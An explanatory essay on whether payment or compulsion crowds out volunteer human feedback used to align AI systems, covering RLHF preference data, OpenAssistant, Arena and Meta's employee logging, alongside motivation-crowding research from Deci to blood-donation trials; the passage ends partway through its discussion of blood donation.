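# Does paying or compelling people crowd out volunteer human feedback for AI alignment?

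## Who gives feedback to AI systems, and on what terms?

Human feedback means people's judgements of what an AI system produces, such as which of two answers is better, whether a reply is harmful, or how well a model did a job. Developers use these judgements to train and test AI systems. Some people volunteer their feedback, some are paid for it, and others supply data because an employer or a product's default settings leave them little choice. Feedback matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend and value, because nobody knows how to write most human values as rules a computer could follow.

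Crowding out happens when a payment, an order or a control makes people less willing to contribute without pay. If this occurs with feedback, a company that starts paying for ratings or requiring them could lose some of the feedback it used to get for free, or the feedback could get worse. How much that would matter depends on what the feedback is for and who gives it.

### From a comparison to a changed model

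Language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin by learning to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. At that stage, a model continues a question instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows one such model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produces George W. Bush's name, then continues with scraps of web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers correct this by first training the model on examples of good answers, then using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train it towards outputs that people prefer. OpenAI set the standard recipe in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT.

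The recipe needs human raters, who see a prompt and two answers and pick the better answer. Each recorded choice is an item of preference data. Some interfaces also have raters score how much better the chosen answer is (an early one at the AI company Anthropic had an eight-point scale), but training usually uses only which answer the rater preferred. The choice is relative, so if both answers are wrong, the rater still picks the less wrong one.

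Developers then train a reward model on many such records. This is usually a copy of the language model, altered so that it outputs a single number, a score, for any answer. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the formula assigns to each choice. Suppose the reward model puts A one point above B. If the rater picked A, the loss is about 0.31 and the correction to the gap between the scores is small. If the rater picked B, the loss is about 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times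 as strong. The stronger correction helps when the rater noticed something the scores had missed and does harm when the rater clicked without reading, but the formula treats both cases the same way.

In the last stage, the language model generates several answers for each of many prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also keep the model close to its starting point, because the score at best approximates what people want, and optimizing for it too strongly produces answers that score well but aren't good.

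People also contribute through red teaming and evaluation. Red teaming is probing an AI system to find harmful or unintended behaviour so that its developers can fix it. Red teamers may be staff, hired specialists or members of the public, as at the hacker conference DEF CON. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) cites DEF CON's red-teaming event as an example of outside scrutiny. Evaluators judge quality, for example by rating models or reviewing papers. Red teaming is useful for finding new failures, so the hundredth report of a known one adds little, whereas preference data benefits from repeated ratings because raters disagree.

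AI models now do much of this judging. Lambert says that machine-generated text has largely replaced human-written example answers. On preference data, Lambert says that academic studies find AI-made comparisons work about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. For evaluation, models can do the scoring, but people still have to create the tests and establish the right answers.

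### Volunteered, paid, and taken by default

Volunteered feedback comes from unpaid people who could decline to give it. A very common form today is pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath a chatbot's answer, which takes a second. Lambert illustrates these buttons with a demonstration site of the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit.

Most of the preference data behind the popular models, however, comes from paid work. AI developers buy it from specialist vendors, whose professional workforces do the comparing. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the data arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyer and vendor first agree on long written instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. Even so, buyers expect to discard a good part of the early batches because of poor quality, and Lambert thinks that data worth millions of dollars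 is probably never used in a final model. He also lists as open questions how hired raters compare with volunteers and whether they "follow the instructions or their innate values".

Meta provides the clearest recent example of compelled contribution. In April 2026 it told employees about a programme that logged their keystrokes and mouse movements to teach AI models how people use menus and keyboard shortcuts. Staff could not opt out at first, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap the programme. In June Meta let people pause the logging for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks, which opponents called inadequate. Meta suspended the programme only after an engineer discovered that the data, including private conversations, was accessible across the company. It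 indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned.

The Meta case shows that compulsion can provoke organised resistance, but it is weak evidence about feedback because keystrokes only record work, and the employees were not asked to judge anything. It is also hard to say what the petition would have achieved alone, since the suspension followed the leak.

Real arrangements often combine these terms. Meta's employees were on salary during the logging. Users of the image generator Midjourney get several pictures for each request and select the one they want. The company uses those selections to fine-tune its models. Users have to choose a picture anyway, so the judgement takes no extra effort, and they may not think of it as giving anything away.

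### OpenAssistant

The fullest record of volunteers doing this work comes from OpenAssistant, which started in January 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. The project aimed to build a chatbot, and a dataset behind it, that anyone could use. LAION, the non-profit that hosted it, appealed for help with "the largest and most open alternative to ChatGPT", and over 13,500 volunteers responded. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that the dataset held 161,443 messages in 35 languages, all but 8,576 of them written by people, and 461,292 quality ratings.

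The organisers cut the work into small tasks. A volunteer could write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant, write the user's next message, label someone else's message for spam, rule-breaking and quality, or rank several replies to the same message. The organisers then merged different people's rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs, which locks in the most lopsided comparisons first and skips any later one that would contradict them. If two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C, then A and B each beat C by three votes to none, and A beats B by two to one, so the merged order is A, B, C.

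Volunteers received no money, but they earned points for each task, with more for harder tasks. The points counted toward daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Many of the points came later, and only if other volunteers ranked a reply highly. Bad ratings could take points away. Volunteer moderators used a separate leaderboard, called the Trollboard, to decide whom to check. It listed the users with the most negative labels, reports and down-votes.

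Volunteers' preferences did not match the project's needs. So many people wanted to write opening prompts that the organisers ran a lottery to decide which prompts would continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the dataset, 52,159 (78 per cent) consist of a single prompt still waiting in that lottery, and only 10,968 are complete. Replying as the assistant took thought and often outside research, so the organisers attached extra rewards to it, though many users also called it the most enjoyable task. The total number of contributions to a volunteer project is therefore hard to interpret without a breakdown by task.

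Effort was also very uneven. Volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, about 46 each on average, but a small number of heavy users did a large share of them. Kilcher and colleagues worry mainly that the data over-represents these people's values. The imbalance also matters for crowding out, because if a change in terms drove away some of the heaviest contributors, the project would lose a far larger share of its feedback than of its volunteers.

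The organisers posted a survey on the project's channel on Discord, a chat service, and 270 people answered, about 2 per cent of the volunteers. Some 89 per cent identified as male, and the median age was 26. For 111 of them, this was their first contribution to any community project. Respondents' education and stated motives varied widely. Of those surveyed, 62 per cent agreed that the tasks were enjoyable and engaging, 41 per cent found them repetitive, and over 95 per cent were glad to have contributed.

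That last figure deserves little weight. The survey reached people who were still on the project's chat channel, and Kilcher and colleagues expected active contributors to be more likely to respond. Most people who had left out of boredom or annoyance would have missed it. The organisers also did not compare the points system with a version that had none. OpenAssistant therefore shows that thousands of people will do this work without pay, but not how much of it they did because of the leaderboards.

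Models trained on the volunteers' data beat the models they started from on most of the standard tests in the paper, usually by a small margin. The reinforcement learning stage brought less consistent gains than OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT. One possible reason, unrelated to how careful the volunteers were, is that they had ranked replies written by people, while OpenAI's raters had ranked output from the model being trained.

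In October 2023 Yannic Kilcher, the project's founder, announced that it was closing. He called it a success because other teams had used its dataset in their own training. The final version of the dataset, oasst2, remains free to download. According to *OpenAssistant is Completed*, Willison's summary of the announcement, the organisers could no longer justify the overhead of the infrastructure and moderation teams. On this account, the project still had enough volunteers but lacked the means to receive, check and store their contributions, which it needed even though the labour was free.

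### Votes in return for access

Arena, a website that began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, was running a far larger unpaid effort in 2026. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena uses the votes to rank models publicly. In *$100M in eight months*, the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports totals of over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, with more than 10 million visitors a month.

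Arena doesn't pay its voters, but it gives them free use of the leading models. It also appeals to their sense of purpose. Under its earlier name, LMArena, it told them that "your preferences have already changed how models are trained", and Angelopoulos compares voting on the site to taking part in a democracy. People usually use the models without voting. His totals work out to about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Whether those who do vote are volunteering or giving feedback in exchange for using the models depends partly on how they see it. Their view may change if they learn that AI developers who buy Arena's evaluations also get samples of users' feedback, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

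Sacra's market-research note *Free user votes replace paid raters* presents these votes as a substitute for the contractors whom companies such as Scale and Mercor pay to grade answers, but they can replace only some of that work. Contractors follow the buyer's instructions, while Arena voters write their own prompts and judge by their own taste. A developer who wants to know what the public likes may well prefer the votes, but they are a poor way to check whether a model followed a long policy.

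AI companies also collect unpaid comparisons inside their own products. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers and asked which they preferred. Lambert reproduces a pair he received, in which the answers were so similar that any choice between them would have been mostly noise. Outsiders know little about how much of this feedback companies gather or how much of it they use in training. Lambert calls the collection of human data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and as of 2026 he knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data along with their methods for collecting it.

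### Quantity, quality and honesty

When the terms of contribution change, the most visible effect is on quantity, meaning how many people take part and how much each does. Quality is separate from quantity and covers how accurate, consistent, careful and varied the contributions are. Honesty is separate from both and concerns whether contributors report what they believe and truthfully describe themselves and how they did the work.

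OpenAssistant ran into a case where quantity, quality and honesty diverged. Its rules required volunteers to write their own replies rather than paste in ChatGPT's, but some pasted them anyway. A volunteer who writes two careful replies in an evening might be able to paste twenty. Each reply might be as good as before or even better, since ChatGPT is fluent and often right, although twenty replies in the same voice would make the dataset less varied. But all twenty would be dishonest, because the volunteer would be presenting them as a person's own work. A leaderboard that counted completed tasks would still rank this volunteer near the top.

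The organisers banned people they caught submitting machine-written text and deleted their contributions. They also searched the messages for phrases such as "as a large language model". That search could catch only people who pasted text without editing out such phrases, and Kilcher and colleagues accept that their checks could not remove all machine-written text.

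## How could a payment or an order make people give less?

Psychologists and economists have proposed several ways a payment could make people give less feedback. It might change how people understand their own motives, what they believe about the task, how others see them, or whether they think they are doing a favour or making a sale. An order might have some of the same effects. Standard economic theory instead treats a payment as one more reason to contribute, so it predicts that people who already give feedback for free will give at least as much when offered money.

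A project that starts paying can still end up with as many contributions as before, or more. Some volunteers may leave or do less, while the money may attract people who would never have worked unpaid. The net effect is the change in total contributions from all these people. Researchers who follow only the existing volunteers can therefore find crowding out even in a growing project, but the total alone can hide it.

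### Lost autonomy and changed self-perception

The psychologist Edward Deci ran three small experiments on this, published as *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). Intrinsic motivation is people's willingness to do a task for its interest or purpose, apart from any reward. To measure it, Deci left people alone with the task and some other things to do, offered no reward, and timed how long they chose to spend on the task. Later researchers widely adopted this method.

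*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes Deci's experiments. In the first, 24 students assembled puzzle blocks into pictured shapes over three sessions on different days. Partway through the first and last sessions, the experimenter left the room on a pretext, and a hidden observer timed how long each student kept working on the puzzles instead of reading magazines. Deci offered one group $1 for each puzzle they solved in the second session, then told them in the third that the money had run out. Both groups spent less of their free time on puzzles in the third session than in the first, but the drop was larger in the paid group. With so few students, the difference was only marginally significant, so it may have been due to chance.

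In the second experiment, two teams of four students wrote headlines for a college newspaper. Deci paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks and then stopped. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team barely improved after the payments ended. But with only one team in each condition, any other difference between the teams could explain the result. Deci also treated speed as a sign of interest, though bored writers may rush too. The third experiment repeated the puzzles with praise instead of money. Students who were praised stayed interested, while interest declined among those who weren't.

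Deci proposed that people like to feel they are the source of their own actions. When pay depends on doing a task, they begin to feel controlled by the money, and the task loses some of its appeal. Praising people for being good at the task can avoid this if the praise doesn't press them to continue. By the same reasoning, an order should do at least as much harm as a payment, because it openly removes the choice.

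A related explanation draws on the psychologist Daryl Bem's proposal that people work out their own motives partly by watching what they do, much as an outsider would. A volunteer who rates chatbot answers for free may conclude that the work must be interesting or worthwhile. If someone pays for the ratings, the money is enough to explain the work, so the volunteer gives less weight to interest. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect.

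In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested how rewards affected preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. They promised one group a reward for drawing, surprised a second group with a reward afterwards, and gave a third group nothing. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the children who had expected the reward later drew less in their free time than the others did, and that their drawings were rated slightly lower for quality. The surprised children also received a reward, so the first group must have been put off by expecting the reward while they drew, not by receiving it.

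Santy and colleagues apply this to the paid platforms where AI developers buy human data. They describe a cycle in which pay reduces workers' interest, workers start taking shortcuts, and buyers respond with more pay and tighter control, which reduces interest further. Their evidence is a comparison with Wikipedia and Reddit, where unpaid people produce high-quality material. The cycle is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the unpaid sites also attract different people and let them choose what to work on.

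### The meta-analysis and its critics

Researchers ran many more experiments of this kind over the next three decades. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 of them. It expressed each result as d, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. A negative d means the rewarded group did less of the task in its free time.

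| Reward | Studies | d for free time spent on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 21 | +0.33 |
| Unexpected reward | 9 | +0.01 |
| Expected reward for taking part in the study, whatever people did there | 7 | −0.14 (could be zero) |
| Expected reward for working on the task | 55 | −0.40 |
| Expected reward for finishing it | 20 | −0.36 |
| Expected reward for doing it well | 32 | −0.28 |

A d of −0.40 is a moderate effect. If free time spent on the task follows a bell curve, about 66 per cent of unrewarded people spend more of it than the average rewarded person does. Much of the evidence comes from children, who reacted more strongly. Among college students, the effect of rewards for working on the task was −0.21, about half the figure for children.

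The largest negative effect, −0.80, came from rewards that varied with performance and left people with less than the maximum, though only seven studies tested this. A feedback project that pays its best raters most would be offering this kind of reward, and most of its raters would get less than the top rate.

The wording of praise also mattered. In one experiment that Deci and colleagues review, participants who heard "Excellent, you should keep up the good work" showed less interest afterwards than those who were told only that they had scored well above average. This result fits the idea of lost autonomy better than it fits Bem's theory, which gives no obvious reason why the word "should" would matter.

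The psychologists Judy Cameron, Robert Eisenberger and David Pierce disputed the whole finding. In meta-analyses from 1994 and 1996, they had concluded that the harm was slight and of little consequence for schools. Deci and colleagues reported that the rival analysis put the average effect of all rewards on free time at −0.06, which could easily be zero, compared with −0.24 in their own. They attributed the difference to the rival analysis's errors, its smaller number of studies, and its averaging of dull tasks with interesting ones. *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) repeated these criticisms and called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed.

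The two sides were closer than this suggests. When people expected a reward they could touch or spend, the critics also found a clear reduction, of −0.25 against Deci and colleagues' −0.36. They disagreed more about rewards for finishing a task or doing it well, where the critics' estimates were small enough to be due to chance. The argument about dull tasks matters for AI feedback because a reward can't undermine enjoyment of a task that nobody enjoys. Many of the OpenAssistant volunteers surveyed found their tasks repetitive, though most enjoyed them.

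The critics also suspected that the loss of interest was temporary, like being full after a meal. But 14 studies that waited more than a week before measuring how much free time children spent on the task found an effect of −0.55, at least as large as the effect straight after the reward. There were no such data for adults. Another complaint was that people in real life receive rewards repeatedly, while most of the experiments gave them in a single session. Deci and colleagues couldn't answer this complaint because they found only two properly controlled studies with repeated rewards, with nine rewarded people in total.

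People's stated interest in the task fell much less than the free time they spent on it, and when all types of reward were combined, stated interest didn't fall at all. Either measure could mislead. For example, a person may stop doing puzzles because they feel the job is over, but still find puzzles interesting.

All these experiments measured what people did after the reward stopped. Deci never denied that money can get people to work while the payments last. His results are therefore most relevant to a project whose organizers pay volunteers for a while and then hope they will continue for free.

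### A payment as bad news

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed a different explanation in 2003. An employer or teacher often knows more about a task than the person about to do it. If the employer offers a large bonus, the worker may reasonably suspect that the task is unpleasant, or that the employer doubts the worker's ability.

Suppose a newcomer values a session of rating answers at 5 and thinks the effort is equally likely to be 2 or 6 on the same scale. The expected effort is 4, so the newcomer agrees to do it. But suppose the organisers know how hard the work is and offer a bonus of 0.5 only when it is hard. A newcomer who sees the bonus concludes that the effort is 6, which is more than the total benefit of 5.5, and declines. The newcomer would agree if the bonus were above 1. An order could also put people off if they take it as a sign that nobody would do the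 work willingly.

This explanation works only if the organiser knows something that the contributor doesn't. Bénabou and Tirole say in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) that it suits children, students and employees, but not people who vote or give blood. People who give AI feedback probably fall between these groups. Someone who has ranked a thousand answers already knows what the work is like and would learn little from a bonus, while a new volunteer might learn a lot. Many OpenAssistant users liked replying as the assistant best, even though that task earned extra points. But nobody compared it with the same task at ordinary points, so the bonus may still have put some newcomers off.

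### A spoiled image

The 2006 paper offers an explanation that does fit donors and volunteers. People contribute partly out of image motivation, the desire to look good to others or to themselves. A payment makes the contribution less impressive.

In the model, each person chooses how much to contribute so as to make this total as large as possible:

(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + μ_a·E[v_a | a, y] − μ_y·E[v_y | a, y]

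Here a is the amount the person contributes, y is the payment for each unit, and C(a) is the time and effort contributing takes. The person's intrinsic value for contributing is v_a, and v_y is how much they value money. Observers can't see either value, so they make their best estimates, E[v_a | a, y] and E[v_y | a, y], from how much the person gave and what it paid. The weight μ_a is how much the person gains from seeming generous, and μ_y is how much they lose by seeming greedy. Each weight is the visibility of the contribution, x, multiplied by how much the person cares about that part of their reputation, γ_a or γ_y.

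Without a payment, a love of money gives nobody a reason to contribute, so a large contribution is good evidence of a high v_a. With a payment, a generous person and a person who simply wants the money may give the same amount. Observers can't tell them apart, so they give each of them only part of the credit. In the version of the model where v_a and v_y follow bell curves and are unrelated to each other, the share of credit that goes to generosity is

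1 / (1 + y²·σ_y² / σ_a²)

where σ_a and σ_y are the standard deviations of v_a and v_y, which measure how widely they vary from person to person. If the two vary equally, a contributor gets full credit when there is no payment, half at a payment of 1, and a fifth at a payment of 2.

For example, suppose contributing costs a person 5, and its intrinsic value and image value to them are 3 each. The benefits total 6, so the person contributes. Now suppose that any payment cuts the image value to 0.5. With a payment of 1, the benefits are 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5, so the person stops contributing. If the payment is above 1.5, the benefits exceed 5 and the person contributes again.

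The net effect of a payment depends on the mix of people. Suppose ten people are like this one, and six others also face a cost of 5 but have an intrinsic value of 4.2 and don't care about their image. Without payment, the ten contribute and the six don't. With a payment of 1, the ten stop and the six start, so the total falls by four. If there were fifteen people in the second group, the same payment would raise the total by five, even though all ten original volunteers would stop. A payment of 2 would get everyone to contribute.

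In the full model, the image value shrinks gradually as the payment grows, and a very small payment need not reduce contributions. Bénabou and Tirole plot one case in which people care about seeming generous but not about seeming greedy. With their numbers, the average contribution is 4 + 3y + 44/(1 + 0.04y²), where y is the payment. The average is 48 with no payment, about 49 at a payment of 1, 41 at a payment of 5, and nearly 49 again at 13. Payments between about 2 and 12.7 bring in less than paying nothing. They chose the numbers to illustrate the effect, so the shape of the curve matters more than the exact payments at which it turns.

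The model predicts a sharp drop at the smallest payments only if people also fear seeming greedy. An unpaid contributor plainly gives something up, but once the payment exceeds roughly what the person's time is worth, they make a profit, and observers may start to read the same act as a sign of greed. In a laboratory, where people have nothing better to do with the hour, almost any payment is a profit. Elsewhere, a programmer who could earn $60 an hour still makes a visible sacrifice by rating answers for $5, so a payment that looks small may be well below the level at which the model predicts the drop.

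Publicity strengthens image motivation, but the effect shrinks as visibility grows. People differ in how much they want to look good, so when contributions become more visible, observers start to suspect showing off. In the model, once visibility is high, making contributions eight times as visible only about doubles the average strength of image motivation. This would limit what a project could gain from a more prominent leaderboard. The model also applies to private giving, because people tend to remember what they did better than why, and may later judge their own character by their actions.

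Orders can also make contributing do less for a person's image. Suppose v_a is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone above 0.5 contributes. Observers then estimate v_a at 0.75 for a contributor and 0.25 for anyone else, a gap of 0.5. Now suppose the organisers compel a random half of everyone to contribute, and observers can't tell which half. The estimate for a contributor drops to about 0.58, because many contributors are now reluctant. The gap shrinks to about 0.33, so willing contributors get less credit for the same work. Some who were only just willing may stop if they aren't compelled.

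### From a favour to a purchase

A well-known case of an incentive backfiring involves a fine for picking children up late from day care. In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini report their 1998 study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind with their children. The researchers counted late pick-ups for four weeks and then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. After twelve weeks the researchers removed the fine and kept counting for another four.

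The six centres that introduced a fine averaged 8 late pick-ups a week each before it, about 16 during the twelve weeks it was in force, and about 19 after it ended. Over the same periods, the average at the four centres without a fine went from 10 to about 9 and then 8.

One explanation is that people change their frame, meaning the kind of exchange they think they are taking part in. At first, parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. The fine put a price on that time, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they want. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest a rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", under which parents still saw the time as something they could buy after the fine was removed.

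Their other explanation is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were often late, even if their sense of obligation stayed the same. The contract didn't specify a penalty, and parents may have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling their child. When the owner imposed only a small fine, they learned that nothing worse was likely to happen, and they still knew this after the fine was cancelled. This resembles the bad-news theory, except that the news was good for the parents and bad for the centre. The gradual rise in lateness over the first few weeks fits this explanation well, since cautious parents would test the limits step by step. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they couldn't rule out either explanation.

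*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the study with ten centres, this time recording each family separately. Lateness again rose under the fine, and it rose further once the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. This makes it somewhat less likely that a general loss of guilt explains the whole rise, because the most punctual families presumably had the most guilt to lose. After the repeat, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the repeat is only a limited check because it had the same design, size of fine and researchers.

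Fines don't always backfire in this way. When a French city began fining late parents at its municipal day-care centres, lateness did not rise over the following year. The city had involved parents in the plans and explained the burden lateness put on staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Any of these differences could explain the result, though the threat of exclusion meant parents couldn't treat the fine as the worst that could happen.

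Gneezy and Rustichini also studied payments in two experiments, reported in *Pay Enough* (1998). In the first, 160 students each received 60 shekels for answering 50 questions from an intelligence test. A quarter were offered nothing more, and the others could earn an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. In the second, pairs of teenagers went from door to door collecting for charity. Thirty pairs were unpaid, thirty received 1 per cent of what they raised, and thirty received 10 per cent.

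| Payment | Average result |
|---|---|
| Test: nothing extra | 28.4 correct answers |
| Test: 0.1 shekels an answer | 23.1 |
| Test: 1 shekel an answer | 34.7 |
| Test: 3 shekels an answer | 34.1 |
| Collecting: unpaid | 239 shekels |
| Collecting: 1 per cent | 154 |
| Collecting: 10 per cent | 219 |

In both experiments, the smallest payment produced the worst result. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that any mention of money leads people to treat the task as paid work, and that a tiny wage gives them little reason to work hard. Students offered larger payments did better on the test than those offered nothing extra, but charity collectors offered larger payments raised only about as much as unpaid collectors.

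The evidence for the drop is weaker than its fame suggests. If the smallest payments had no effect, differences as large as those found between them and no payment would still turn up by chance in nearly one comparison in ten. Much of the gap also came from people who hardly tried. On the test, 11 of the 40 students offered the smallest payment got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with 6 of the 40 offered nothing extra. Without these students, the difference was no longer significant. Among the collectors, nine pairs paid 1 per cent brought back nothing, compared with three unpaid pairs. If this pattern is real, a token payment mainly makes some people give up, and a project would see the effect more clearly in the number of idle contributors than in the average contribution.

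Most people don't expect a small payment to make people give less. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to decide what bonus, if any, to offer someone taking the test, and to pay it out of their own earnings. 46 offered the 0.1 shekels. A project's organisers could easily make the same choice.

### Telling the explanations apart

A payment can reduce giving under all of these explanations, but they differ on which payments do so, whether publicity matters, and what happens when the payments end.

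| Explanation | Small and large payments | Public and private giving | After payment ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost autonomy or changed self-perception | Larger payments do more lasting harm, though they may raise effort while they last | Little difference | Interest stays below its starting level |
| Bad news | A bigger bonus is worse news, but may be large enough to make up for it | Little difference; newcomers react most | The effect lasts until experience corrects it |
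| Spoiled image | Modest payments can reduce giving; large ones make up for the lost credit | Stronger in public; in private only self-image is at stake | Giving recovers once people know it is unpaid again |
| Market frame | A token payment is worse than none; larger ones bring more effort | Little difference | People may keep treating the task as a sale |

The day-care results suggest that image isn't the only explanation, because lateness stayed high after the fine ended, for as long as the researchers kept counting. The evidence on publicity is thin. The smallest payment cut the charity collections, which the organisers had promised to make public, by 36 per cent, and the test scores by 19 per cent. Image theory predicts a larger fall in public, but the two tasks differed in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

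A feedback project could separate some of these explanations by holding a public lottery to decide which volunteers it pays. Volunteers would know that payment depended on luck, so they could not take it as a sign that the task was hard. If the paid volunteers still did less than the others, the project could rule out that explanation. It could then pay some of them privately and name others publicly, to test whether people do less because they worry that being paid makes them look less generous. Stopping all payments after a few weeks would show whether the paid volunteers continue to do less.

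## Did paying blood donors reduce or spoil the supply?

The argument over whether payment drives out volunteers began largely with blood. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where unpaid volunteers gave essentially all the blood, with the United States, where many donors sold it. He argued that a market in blood makes people less willing to donate and gives donors a reason to hide illnesses that could infect patients. Researchers have since found fairly good evidence that small gifts don't reduce the amount of blood people give. There is much less evidence on the effects of cash, or on people who have never given before.

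### Titmuss and the economists

The United States collected roughly six million units of blood a year in the mid-1960s. Titmuss (1971) estimated in *The Gift of Blood* that about a third came from people who sold it. Another 52 per cent came from people settling a debt or meeting a contract. Hospitals, for example, charged patients for blood and waived the charge if the patients or their relatives replaced it. Soldiers and prisoners supplied about 5 per cent, and only about 9 per cent came from people giving freely to strangers. Titmuss admitted that some of his figures rested on "informed guesswork".

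Titmuss also thought the market for blood was growing. In New York City, the paid share of blood rose from 14 per cent in 1952 to 55 per cent in 1966, while the freely given share fell from 20 per cent in 1956 to about 1 per cent in 1966. He concluded that commercial blood banks had expanded partly at the expense of voluntary programmes.

Many later writers say that Titmuss also expected payment to shrink the total supply. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, say this is a misreading and that he predicted waste and high costs instead. His own comparison of the United States with England and Wales showed no obvious shortfall. The economist Robert Solow, reviewing Titmuss's book in *Blood and Thunder* (1971), noted that both seemed to collect about three donations a year for every hundred people. But the United States wasted at least 10 per cent of its blood, against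 1 or 2 per cent in England and Wales.

Titmuss had a stronger case on safety. Blood can carry hepatitis, a liver infection, and laboratories at the time could not detect it before a transfusion. In effect, Titmuss wrote, "the patient is the laboratory". Doctors had to rely on donors to admit that they had been ill, and people selling blood had a reason to hide it that volunteers did not, because they would lose the fee. Solow cites reports that 3.6 per cent of American transfusion patients later developed hepatitis, while no British study had put the figure above 1 per cent.

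Solow accepted this part of the argument. According to Dissent's *The Blood Debate and Altruism*, two other prominent reviewers, Kenneth Arrow and Nathan Glazer, at least praised Titmuss for exposing waste and disease in the American system. But Solow found it far-fetched that a market in blood makes volunteers less generous. He wrote that he had often failed to turn up at his local blood drive, but never because other donors were paid. Glazer asked students during a blood drive at Harvard, and none of them mentioned paid donors either.

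Solow suspected that Titmuss had cause and effect reversed, and that commercial blood banks had spread because American volunteers weren't giving enough. He pointed out that Seattle wasted less than 2 per cent of its blood even though it seemed to have commercial blood banks. He also argued that Britain and the United States differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what payment does.

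People may feel less inclined to give blood without knowing why, so their own explanations aren't enough to show whether payment put them off. To find out, researchers needed to make different offers to similar people.

### The Swedish experiment

Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), tested this on 262 students at Gothenburg University who did not already give blood. After a nurse gave a short talk about donation, the researchers divided the students at random among three rooms. In each room, they used a questionnaire to invite students to take the health examination that Swedes must pass before they can give blood. The examination would take about half an hour, including a bus ride to the hospital for a blood-pressure check and a blood test.

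The researchers offered one group nothing for taking the examination and a second group 50 kronor (about $7 at the time). The third group could either take the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

| Offer | Women who agreed | Men who agreed | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 52% (28 of 54) | 29% (10 of 35) | 43% |
| 50 kronor | 30% (15 of 50) | 37% (13 of 35) | 33% |
| 50 kronor to keep or give to charity | 53% (26 of 49) | 33% (13 of 39) | 44% |

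These figures count people who agreed to take the examination. Students who agreed took it right away but waited about a month to learn whether they could become donors. Mellström and Johannesson did not record whether any of them later gave blood.

The payment reduced agreement among women by almost half. If payment made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about once in forty experiments. The payment had no significant effect among men, and the fall for everyone together, from 43 to 33 per cent, could also be chance.

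There are reasons to doubt the result for women. Mellström and Johannesson hadn't predicted a difference between the sexes, and splitting a sample after the fact makes a chance finding more likely. When they adjusted for which faculty the women came from, the fall narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Niza and colleagues add that larger studies have not reproduced the difference between women and men. The students were also an unusual group, because they had answered advertisements that had to say the study concerned blood donation. Even the "unpaid" students received lottery tickets worth 50 kronor for coming.

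The charity option helps explain why payment might put people off. Among those who agreed when offered the option, 20 of the 26 women and 9 of the 13 men gave the money away. If the offer of money removed people's interest in helping, the option shouldn't have mattered, because anyone who took the 50 kronor could have donated it afterwards. Mellström and Johannesson suggest that the option let people show they weren't doing it for the money, which fits the theory of image motivation. A feedback project could cheaply add a similar option, though the evidence that it works comes from only 99 women.

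### Combining the trials

Niza and colleagues searched for every randomised trial of incentives for blood donors published by the end of 2011. They found seven, involving 93,328 people in the United States, Switzerland and Sweden. The incentives were worth between $3 and $15 and included T-shirts, gift cards, lottery tickets and free cholesterol tests.

Only five of the trials had results that could be combined, and they gave an odds ratio of 1.22. This means that the odds of giving blood (the chance that a person gives divided by the chance that they don't) were 1.22 times as high with an incentive as without one. If 10 per cent of people would give anyway, about 12 per cent would give when offered an incentive. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 1.63, which is equivalent to between about 9 and 15 per cent of people giving.

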